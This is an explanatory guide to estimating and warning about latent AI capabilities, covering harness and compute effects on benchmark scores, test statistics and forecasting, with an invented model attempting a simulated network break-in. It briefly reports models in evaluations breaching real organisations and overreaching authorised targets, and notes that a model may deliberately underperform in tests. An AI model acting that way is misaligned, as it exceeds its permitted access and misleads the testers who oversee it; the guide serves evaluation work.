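# How to warn about latent AI capabilities that may appear suddenly under new conditions

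## What a latent capability is and why it can appear suddenly

A latent capability is something an AI system could do under attainable conditions but does not do in its present or tested form. The change that brings it out, called the unlocking condition, may be more computing time, better tools, further training or new access. Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and use the results to set safeguards. If a model has latent capabilities, those results understate what it can do. Someone who suspects a latent capability is in roughly the position of a seismologist who knows where a fault runs but not when it will slip. Work on how to warn about such capabilities therefore draws on both AI testing and the older practice of warning the public about earthquakes, volcanoes and storms.

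### One model, two scores

In September 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests for AI systems, tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in two set-ups. The benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported best results of 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in the other.

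The two runs used the same model but different harnesses. A harness (or scaffold) is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it in steps. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses a long game record instead of cutting it off.

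The two headline figures come from different reasoning settings, and the gap is wider when the setting is the same. At "high" effort, Astra scored 54.8% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100 for the 62.7% run.

OpenAI had seen the same effect two months earlier. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI engineers traced the poor results of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. As a result, the model had to work out each game afresh at every turn. With both settings changed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.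 OpenAI had an interest in reporting a higher score, but the larger jump was measured by ARC Prize, which had no such interest.

People other than a model's developer can apparently also bring out a latent ability without retraining the model. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims that its harness raised the score of Anthropic's already released Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. The company reported these figures itself, so they need an independent check.

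Testers use the term elicitation for the deliberate attempt to get a model to show the most it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the same model does with better elicitation. Here it was 37 percentage points. Winning puzzle games is harmless, but if the benchmark had measured break-ins to computer networks, a safety decision based on the Standard run alone would have underestimated what the model could do.

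Carelessness about the harness can also mislead in the other direction. TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that same harness.

### Three claims behind "the model could do this"

When people say that a model could do something dangerous, they may mean that it has the ability but nobody has drawn it out, or that it lacks the ability but further training would create it. They may also mean that the developer knows of the ability and holds it back with safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters on what users send and receive, or restricted access. A warning is hard to act on unless it specifies which of these is meant, because the evidence and the remedy differ for each.

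If a model has an ability that a test doesn't draw out, a better test can reveal it, so a poor test that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the ability is absent. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from CFG, uses lying as an example. One lie in a hundred tests is strong evidence that a model can lie, but if the model never lies, the tests show only that it didn't lie in those hundred situations. Better prompts or a better harness may be enough to unlock such an ability.

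If the ability has to be created, someone must be able to train the model further and have suitable data and enough computing power. Fewer people can do that, and it usually takes longer.

If safeguards hold the ability back, the uncertainty is about whether the safeguards will hold. Developers can measure the ability by testing the model with them switched off. For instance, OpenAI reported in its launch post for Astra that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases on an evaluation of overreach. That figure reflects what the model tends to do more than what it can do, but the same method can show what a model could do if its safeguards failed.

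### Drawing out an ability or creating one

Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the first two claims. Most of the disagreement is about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. When a model solves a problem only after this training, researchers check whether the ability is new by giving the base model, the version from before the training, many more attempts at the same problem. They measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

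*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes such a check on 29 school-mathematics problems. When it always gave its most likely answer, a small model got these problems wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each. Lucky guesses explain little of this, since 23.5% of the base model's single attempts were correct. Training made the model reliably solve problems that it could already solve some of the time.

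The experiment in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) suggests instead that reinforcement learning can create new capabilities. On one family of problems, the starting model solved nothing in 128 attempts, but after reinforcement learning in stages it solved the whole family. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that training on sub-tasks the model can already solve builds chains of reasoning that were absent before. Any such result remains uncertain, because a model that fails a given problem 128 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 2%.

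Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question can't be answered without specifying the state of the base model. Qu taught three small language models two operations on a five-digit string, rotating it by one place and adding three to its first digit. Each model learned to do either operation almost perfectly on its own, but none solved any test problem that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. Qu then gave all three the same reinforcement learning. Two still solved none of the combined problems, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, solved about 48% on a single attempt. This was probably because, according to its logs, it had already solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once before that training, so reinforcement learning had some successes to reward.

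These are toy tasks and tiny models, but the result should worry testers. All three models scored near-perfectly on the parts and zero on the whole task, yet one of them needed only a single round of training to gain the ability.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) bases its distinction on the set of behaviours that a model can produce in practice on a finite budget. Training that makes behaviours within that set more likely is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. The boundary between the two therefore depends on the budget. A success that occurs once in 10,000 attempts is outside the set for a tester who samples 64 times but inside it for an attacker who samples a million times.

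Someone writing a warning does not have to settle the dispute, since an ability counts as latent either way if the conditions for it are attainable. They do need to state the budget the claim assumes, because that determines who could unlock the ability and how soon.

### Why the change can be sudden

The conditions that unlock a capability mostly change in steps, such as when a developer switches on a setting or a company publishes a new harness. Between these events, they stay the same. Astra's best score, for example, jumped from below 70% to above 80% without anyone observing a gradual rise.

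A model's chance of completing a long task also depends on the number of steps. An invented model, Model M, attempts a simulated break-in to a company network that requires 50 steps in sequence. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt, it completes the task with probability p^50. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula ln(0.5)/ln(p) for the number of steps at which the model has a 50% chance of completing a task.

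| Success per step | Success on all 50 steps | Task length with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | about 14 steps |
| 98% | 36% | about 34 steps |
| 99% | 60% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | about 690 steps |

If a model has a 90% success rate on each step, a tester who ran the whole task 100 times would more likely than not see no successes. A harness that caught most of the errors and raised the per-step success rate to 99% would raise the success rate for the whole task to about 60%.

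The arithmetic assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that the steps are independent, and that the model cannot repair a mistake. None of these assumptions holds exactly. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a simple running sum, gave them the plan and all the numbers, and found that accuracy per step fell as the task went on. The models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones, though models that reason before answering did not show this effect. Mistakes that cause more mistakes push the true figure below the table's, while repairs push it above. Uneven difficulty also pushes it above, because a model that averages 90% may be near-perfect on some tasks and very poor at others.

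Measurements of whole tasks have not settled which of these matters most. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure per minute a human would need for the task fitted data from the evaluator METR about as well as METR's own curve. At a constant risk, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord has since concluded that the risk declines during a task. Zhao also shows that the declining curve behind such conclusions can arise even if the risk within each task is constant or rising. The table is therefore a guide to the shape of the effect but a poor basis for predicting a particular model's score.

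Training can also produce a jump in another way, which Li and Liu describe mathematically. When reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, the logarithm of the odds between two behaviours shifts by the difference in their rewards divided by β, which sets how strongly the model is held to that earlier behaviour. Suppose the base model shows one behaviour once in 10,000 attempts and another the rest of the time. A shift of 5 raises the rare behaviour to about 1.5%, a shift of 9.2 to 50%, and a shift of 14 to 99%. As the shift grows steadily from 0 to 14, nearly all the visible change comes in the second half.

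### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

An older argument about sudden abilities is about larger models rather than one model under new conditions. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody can predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Three-digit addition is a standard example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) collects figures showing that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

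Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump came from how the answers were scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that all-or-nothing scores jump while the underlying probability of each correct piece of text rises smoothly. This is the same multiplication as in the table, because a four-digit answer counts only if all four digits are right.

Berti and colleagues object that the partial-credit measure Schaeffer's group used treats 2724 as one small slip from the correct 9724, although it is wrong by 7,000. They add that some tasks show jumps even under smooth measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes many models trained on the same task from different random starting points. At many sizes, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, so a curve drawn through single models jumps whenever it crosses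 from one group to the other. Berti and colleagues also describe Sun and Wang's study of thousands of public models, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The two findings are compatible, because an average over many models can rise smoothly while individual models jump.

Both sides of the old dispute are useful for warnings. Harm often depends on completing the whole task, and the score for whole-task completion is the one that jumps. Scores on parts of the task tend to change earlier, and a tester can watch those.

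### Forecasts, warnings and alarms

A forecast gives the probability of an event within a stated period. A warning adds the event's consequences and what particular people should do about them, and it has to reach those people before the event. An alarm signals that the event has begun. Everyday usage is looser. For example, earthquake "early warning" systems send their messages after the fault has started to slip, so they are alarms by these definitions.

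For Model M, a forecast would give the chance that, by a certain date, somebody publishes a harness good enough for the 50-step break-in. A warning would give network defenders a list of what to repair before then. An alarm would be a report that someone had used the harness on a real network.

A complete warning has seven parts. The figures for Model M are invented.

- The hazard: what the model would do, and in whose hands. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends naming the actor and what that actor already has, because the same model may add little for a state agency and a great deal for a novice. For Model M, the hazard is a 50-step network break-in by criminals with ordinary skills.
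- The unlocking condition: a harness that raises success per step from 90% to 99%.
- The probability: 10% to 30% that such a harness becomes available. Where nobody can defend a number, a developer may instead make a precautionary designation, treating the model as having crossed a danger threshold because the evidence cannot show that it has not.
- The time window: the next six months. A probability without a period attached cannot turn out right or wrong.
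- The consequence: what the break-ins would cost and whom they would affect, along with the obstacles that would still stand in an attacker's way.
- The action: what each recipient should do now, such as repairing the weaknesses that Model M exploited in testing.
- The date of review: the day on which the issuer will confirm, change or withdraw the warning. Without one, the warning about Model M could still be in circulation long after the developer had retired the model.

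## Finding the capability and the changes that would bring it out

The hazard and the unlocking condition named in a warning usually come from testing. Testers have to change the set-up deliberately and see which changes bring out the capability.

### The order of work

Two guides together provide a workable order of steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the practice of large AI developers. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

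Testers start from a harm, ask experts what stops most people from causing it today, and then test whether the model removes that obstacle. In biology the obstacle may be laboratory skill, so a test would measure whether novices can carry out a laboratory procedure with the model's help. For Model M, the obstacle is the skill needed to keep a long intrusion on course. Experts sometimes pick the wrong obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails to devise new biological threats but could still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested.

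Next they name an actor and a budget. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. The budget covers money per attempt, the number of attempts, and skill in building tools. It also covers whether the actor has the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), since anyone who has them can retrain the model freely. AISI adds the expertise to write good prompts and judge the answers. The criminal group in the Model M example has $1,000 for computing and a month for the project.

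Testing the model as shipped gives a baseline. A model scores zero whether it refuses a task or can't do it, so developers also test versions that refuse less. If the new model is clearly weaker than an older one that experts consider safe, a developer may stop testing there. The comparison only works if both models had the same harness and computing time.

Testers then change one condition and hold the rest fixed. They may give the model a prompt that breaks the task into parts, give it access to a command line, use software to pick the best of several answers, or have copies of the model criticise one another. AISI's researchers run a pilot first and report the changes that did nothing as well as those that helped, so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

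Changing one thing at a time identifies the cause of an improvement, but it can miss changes that only work together. For example, extra computing time does little if the harness doesn't keep track of what the model has already tried. When AISI raised the computing budgets for its security tests, it also had to add software that condenses the record of earlier work. Testers therefore finish by combining the changes that looked promising, including some that did little on their own.

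### Kinds of change that need no new model

Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from a better base model. Three kinds are available now.

- Inference gain comes from more inference compute, the computing that a model uses while it works on a task, as opposed to the computing used to train it. The model may think for longer or make more attempts.
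- Systems gain comes from what people build around or add to the model after its standard training: tools, prompts, harnesses, teams of several models, or extra training for a narrow use. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software.
- Asset gain comes from something that the developer and the testers don't have, such as classified data, unpublished software flaws or specialised military hardware.

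Three other changes may matter more in the future. Embodiment puts a model in control of a robot, so a mistake or a successful manipulation has physical effects. Continual learning would let a model keep changing as people use it, so it could drift away from the version that passed its tests. Diffusion covers the effects of very many AI systems acting at once. For instance, trading agents could react to one another and set off a cascade that no test of a single agent would reveal.

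These kinds of gain differ in who can bring them about. Anyone with money can buy inference compute. A good harness takes skill to build, but once its design is public anybody can copy it. Only a few organisations hold classified assets, so far fewer actors could bring out a latent capability that depends on them.

The boundaries between these categories are loose. Fine-tuning a model for a narrow purpose counts as systems gain although it alters the model itself, and an internet connection could count as a tool or as an asset. Real cases also combine categories. For example, a system that searches for security flaws needs both good tools and enough compute to try many attacks. A warning should therefore name the particular change as well as its category.

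### What more computing time brings out

The clearest recent measurements of inference gain come from security tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes runs in which the institute raised the number of tokens (short pieces of text that models read and write) that each model could use per task. AISI then estimated each model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million.

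For current frontier models, AISI estimates that the same change in budget raises the time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate needs more caution because it extends the fitted curve past the longest task in the suite, which AISI notes elsewhere takes a person 12 hours.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token cap cuts them off first. By AISI's figures, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures and learned little about whether the models could complete the attack.

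The extra compute is inexpensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports joint work with the security firm Irregular, in which models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 to 50 million. With the 50-million-token budget, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the larger budgets.

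Returns diminish as the token budget grows, because each doubling added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a little over 5 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would require a budget of roughly 100 million tokens.

Security tasks may be unusually responsive to increases in inference compute. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models the same simple harness and five attempts at each task under each of two feedback conditions. They compared scores at the compute budget common in published tests with scores at a much larger one.

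| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
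| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on mathematics and expert questions varied widely between models, and the mathematics set had only 12 problems. The gains on the coding benchmarks were small partly because the starting token budgets were already large. AISI found that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%, so most of the benefit came below the usual token limit. This doesn't explain the result on HealthBench, where performance barely changed even though the budget rose more than 600-fold.

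Even on HealthBench, the models gained about 14 points when McFadyen and colleagues let them submit repeated answers and credited the best one. The models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user would get that benefit only by recognising the best answer, which may take a doctor if the question is medical.

Feedback had a similar effect on scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated submissions added 25 points when the harness showed the model whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it didn't. Someone attacking a network usually gets this feedback automatically, because a login either works or fails. Testers who withhold it may underestimate what an attacker could do.

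### What better software brings out

*Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a measured example of systems gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for models to repair, changing only the harness moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives both figures as percentage points. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now rates the benchmark "Flawed", which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of coding skill. The rating matters less when comparing harnesses on the same problems, though a faulty problem can favour one harness by accident.

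In cybersecurity, too, AISI found that better access to tools consistently raised scores on its evaluations, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

A new harness may change how much each success costs more than how often the model succeeds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compares several coding harnesses on two models. When harnesses ran the same model, their pass rates differed by at most 8 points, and nearly all of those differences could have been due to chance. But the number of tokens spent per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. If a harness cut the cost of an attack from $400 to $10, many more people could afford to use an ability the model already had.

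The best harness depends on the model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used public data on 18 models, most of which had run under both a general harness and one built for the benchmark. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, changing the harness sometimes gave the same accuracy at a hundredth of the cost. On GAIA, a test of general assistant work, the same change helped some models and hurt others. Testers who borrow the best harness for one model can therefore understate what another can do. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialised harnesses may suit their benchmarks too closely, and they used only one general harness for comparison.

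In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues measured the gains from cheap additions to a model by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Gundlach and colleagues summarise some techniques as worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute, and one agent harness was worth about 10-fold. Goemans and colleagues cite about 1,000-fold for specialised data. These estimates showed that the effect could be large, but developers have since replaced the models and harnesses they describe.

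### What new access brings out

Testers find it hard to measure how much a model would gain from an asset such as secret data, because by definition they don't have the asset. A developer can work with a national security agency that holds the data, but the result will be little help in estimating the gain for another agency with different secrets. The practical course is to name the asset in the warning and admit that nobody outside the organization holding it can estimate the gain.

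Ordinary internet access is easier to study, and in 2026 several developers learned about it by accident. In July, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic had traced the breaches to misconfigured evaluations, some from April. The testers had unintentionally given the models internet access, and the models reached real systems. In August, METR published an investigation of a separate incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

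In both cases the models already had the skill, and the network connection let them use it on real targets. Testers who measure a model only in a simulation meant to be sealed should therefore list network access among the conditions they have not tested, and check that the simulation is sealed.

### What a failed test shows

Model M's testers had the model, as shipped, attempt the 50-step break-in 60 times. It failed every time, and none of the failures was a refusal.

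If the true success rate is q, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for q gives the usual 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 4.9% for 60 attempts. If Model M's true success rate were 4.9%, it would fail all 60 attempts about one time in 20, and at higher rates it would do so less often.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
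|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The top row matters because large evaluations often make about five attempts per task under each condition. Even if all five fail, the model's true success rate could be almost half. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a rough upper limit on the success rate.

If the 50 steps in Model M's task are equally hard and independent, a 4.9% success rate on the whole task corresponds to about 94% on each step. So we can't tell from the 60 failures whether Model M gets 90% of its steps right or 94%, which would put it much closer to completing the task.

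The testers then gave Model M ten times the inference compute and better tools. It succeeded in 9 of 60 attempts, or 15%. The 95% interval is about 8% to 26% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. On the same simple assumptions, a 15% success rate on the whole task corresponds to about 96% on each step. If the changes had done nothing, all nine successes would have fallen in the same group of attempts only about three times in 1,000, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

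The new rate is three times the old upper bound, but the two results don't conflict, because the 4.9% bound applied only to Model M with its original compute and tools. It would have been wrong to shorten the bound to "Model M succeeds less than 5% of the time", which leaves out those conditions.

The testers changed compute and tools together, so they know that the combination works but not whether the compute, the tools or both were responsible. All 120 attempts had the same simulated target, so the results don't cover other networks. More attempts on that target would narrow its interval but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about other networks.

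Testers need to read the records of failed attempts as well as count the failures, because an attempt can fail for reasons unrelated to ability. When METR compared harnesses in early 2026, it found that its scoring software had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Other attempts fail because the model runs out of tokens. If 20 of Model M's 51 failures under the improved conditions ended that way, 15% would be a minimum estimate of its success rate with a larger token budget.

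A flat curve is hard to interpret for the same reason. A score that is still rising when the tokens run out is only a lower bound on the model's capability, but one that has stopped rising may have hit the tester's limit on turns or time. In McFadyen and colleagues' data on The Last Ones, the curves flattened for both the oldest and the newest model. The oldest probably couldn't get any further, while the newest had already completed most of the milestones.

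The Frontier Model Forum recommends sorting obstacles by how easily an adversary could remove them. A bad prompt takes minutes to fix. A determined group can overcome some other limits in particular circumstances, while others are real gaps in the model's ability. Only real gaps offer much reassurance, and only for a limited time, because outsiders often improve their techniques quickly after a release. Some developers therefore add a safety margin or set a date for retesting. A model may also deliberately underperform in a test.

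### Published results that leave out the set-up

Warnings often rely on tests that other people ran, and many published tests leave out the details needed to interpret a failure. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other fields. They could retrieve and read the full text of about 4,800.

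Only 18.4% of those full texts included the test date. Of the 524 papers whose main model had a reasoning setting, 111 (21.2%) reported which setting was used. The setting can change the result a great deal, as Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores show. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

Small losses can add up. If nine separate choices, such as an older model, no tools or a short time limit, each keep 95% of the achievable performance, together they keep 63%. At 90% each, they keep 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor present this as an illustration, because in practice one strong setting can make up for a weak one.

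The audit has limits. A language model extracted the data from the papers, and the search probably found about 60% of the relevant ones. Reporting is better in leading journals, where an earlier audit of 159 medical papers found that about half included the test date. The main limit is that Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any tests, so they don't know how many of the reported failures would be successes today.

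A published failure is almost no evidence of safety if the set-up isn't described, because it shows only that some version of the model failed under some conditions. For someone writing a warning, a published success is more useful even without those details, because it proves that at least one set-up works.

### The case for a small gap

Sceptics argue that the base model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and most other striking demonstrations used a model at or near the frontier, and no harness would have enabled a much weaker model to do the same work. On this view, people who issue warnings should focus more on new models than on new harnesses.

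They add that the gap has shrunk. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools. As a result, models readily show much of the ability that users once had to work to elicit. Running a current model with extra compute may only reveal what the next model will do with much less.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. METR expected critics to think the companies' harnesses were much better, so it tested both kinds on the same tasks and resampled the results many times to see how often each came out ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 to 32 million tokens barely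 changed its estimated time horizon.

Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model matters but reply that the danger also depends on how many people can use a capability. If a cheap harness lets an older or freely available model do what only the best model could do last year, many more actors can cause the harm, even though the best model is no more capable than before. They cite a small open model with 4 billion parameters that matched larger reasoning models once users combined many of its attempts.

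The evidence on computing time also counts against the claim that the gap is shrinking everywhere. In AISI's security tests, newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so a fixed budget missed more of what the newer models could do. METR's result doesn't contradict this, because it covers only two models and mostly software tasks, and the smaller of its two budgets was already more than three times the 2.5 million tokens at which AISI's comparison began.

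The sceptics are probably right about ordinary programming with a mature harness and a generous budget, where developers have already done most of the elicitation. Their argument is weak for long security tasks and for unfamiliar tasks such as the ARC-AGI-3 games. Testers have to measure the gap for the specific harm they are assessing, because a small gap in one field is poor evidence of a small gap in another.

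### The record a warning needs

By the end of testing, the issuer should have a list of the conditions the testers tried and those they didn't, with the cost of each. The costs show whether the testers could reasonably have done more and indicate which actors could create the same conditions.

Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. It tends to be high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point on that curve is a fair guess at what a sensible attacker would spend.

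The record for Model M might look like this. All the figures are invented, and the costs are for 60 attempts unless the table says otherwise.

| Condition | Successes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| As shipped, 5 million tokens per attempt | 0 of 60 | $60 |
| 50 million tokens and better tools | 9 of 60 | $600, plus two weeks of an engineer's time |
| 50 million tokens, original tools | Untested | About $600 |
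| 5 million tokens, better tools | Untested | About $60 |
| 500 million tokens and better tools | Untested | About $6,000 |
| A harness with 99% success per step | Untested; nobody has built one | Unknown |
| Further training on break-ins | Untested | About $50,000, plus access to the weights |
| Secret software flaws held by a state agency | Untested | Testers can't obtain them |

Each success under the improved conditions cost about $67 in computing. The criminal group in the example could afford about 100 attempts with its $1,000. With tools as good as the testers', it would expect around 15 successes against this simulated network. Access to such tools may matter more than the money, so the testers should record how hard the tools were to build and whether anyone has published something similar.

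Testing two of the untested conditions would cost about $660 in total and would show whether compute or tools made the difference. The testers should do this before anyone issues a warning, because defenders would prepare differently for a threat that needs only money than for one that needs particular software. A developer can afford to test with 500 million tokens, and the criminals could afford ten attempts at about $100 each.

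Each entry also needs the exact versions of the model and harness, the date, the limits on time and turns, and any feedback the model received. Harnesses can change without being renamed. For instance, Epoch substantially upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness in February 2026, so the same model can score differently before and after that month.

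## Estimating how likely it is to appear within a given time

The record for Model M includes a harness that nobody has built. The warning that somebody could publish one at any time doesn't help a network defender decide how much to spend this year, because it is true whether the chance is 1% or 90%.

### From "at any time" to a probability

A forecaster starts by estimating r, how many times per year they expect the unlocking condition to arrive, and q, the chance that the capability works in real use once the condition has arrived.

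Suppose the condition is equally likely to arrive on any day. Split a period of T years into n short intervals, so that the chance of an arrival in each is about rT/n. The chance that every interval passes without an arrival is then (1 − rT/n)^n, which approaches exp(−rT) as the intervals get shorter. The chance of at least one arrival is therefore 1 − exp(−rT). An arrival matters only if the capability then works, so the probability that the capability appears within T years is

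P(T) = q(1 − exp(−rT)).

Model M's testers put r at 0.5, or one arrival every two years on average, and q at 0.4. For a six-month window, rT is 0.25, and 1 − exp(−0.25) is about 0.22. Multiplying by 0.4 gives about 9%.

| Window | Chance that the harness arrives (q = 1) | Chance that the capability appears (q = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22% | 9% |
| 1 year | 39% | 16% |
| 3 years | 78% | 31% |
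| 10 years | 99% | 40% |

The sample warning about Model M gave a 10% to 30% chance that the harness becomes available within six months, and the 22% in the table falls inside that range. The right-hand column levels off at 40% because P(T) can never exceed q. Almost all the uncertainty over a decade is therefore about q. When the window is only a few months, P(T) is close to q × r × T, so doubling q or r roughly doubles the answer.

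We set q at 0.4 because results from one simulated network may not carry over to real ones, where defenders notice intruders and respond. This is separate from the success rate per attempt. Model M succeeded in 15% of its improved attempts on the simulated network, which is high enough for criminals who can try 100 times. But if the results don't carry over, all 100 attempts may fail. A long quiet period after a harness appears would be a reason to lower q.

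The formula also assumes that people can use the harness on the day it arrives. If criminals needed two months to adapt it, only arrivals in the first four months of a six-month window would count, and the estimate would fall from 9% to about 6%.

### Where the rate comes from and why it may rise

Testers can estimate r by counting past harness improvements of the required size. Suppose they find two in the past four years. That gives a rate of 0.5 a year, but two events are very little evidence, so the standard 95% interval is wide, from about 0.06 to 1.8 a year. With q at 0.4, the probability that the capability appears within six months could be anywhere from 1% to 24%. The probability that the harness arrives in that time could be anywhere from 3% to 59%, a much wider range than the 10% to 30% in the sample warning. To justify the narrower range, the testers would need other evidence,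 such as knowledge of harness projects already under way.

If the rate is constant, the chance of a suitable harness appearing in the next six months is still 22% after a year without one. This assumption is reasonable when many unconnected groups could each make the advance, but poor when the advance depends mostly on one scheduled event. If a company has announced a new harness for March, for example, most of the probability should be assigned to March.

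Falling costs also break the assumption by increasing the number of groups that can try. If ten groups are working on the harness and each succeeds at a rate of 0.05 a year, r is 0.5. If cheaper computing lets another 30 groups join, r rises to 2. Falling costs also let more groups do further training. A training run that costs $50,000 today is too expensive for a group with $10,000, but if the price halves every year, that group can afford it in a little over two years.

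When the rate changes over time, the forecaster replaces rT with the area under the rate's curve over the window. If Model M's rate starts at 0.5 and doubles every year, the three-year probability is almost 40%, the maximum set by q, compared with 31% at a constant rate. The six-month probability rises only from 9% to 10%. Short windows are therefore safer to forecast, because a wrong guess about the trend changes the result less.

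A capability may also have more than one unlocking condition. Suppose further training would unlock the break-in at a rate of 0.1 a year, with q at 0.8. That route alone gives a 21% chance over three years. If the two routes were independent, the chance that at least one works would be about 45%. They probably aren't, since a network that Model M can't break into with a new harness may well keep out a retrained version too, so the combined chance lies between 31% and 45%.

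Some conditions are easier to forecast than others. Goemans and colleagues think developers can't yet base safety decisions on such forecasts. They think forecasting is most promising for inference gain, which follows measurable trends. They consider gains from tools and harnesses harder to extrapolate, and gains from secret assets harder still. No trend predicts when somebody will build Model M's missing harness, so estimating its rate takes counting and judgement.

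### Looking for a sign that comes first

The formula assumes that no sign precedes a capability's arrival. If something measurable reliably came first, a forecaster could watch for it and predict the arrival within a much narrower window.

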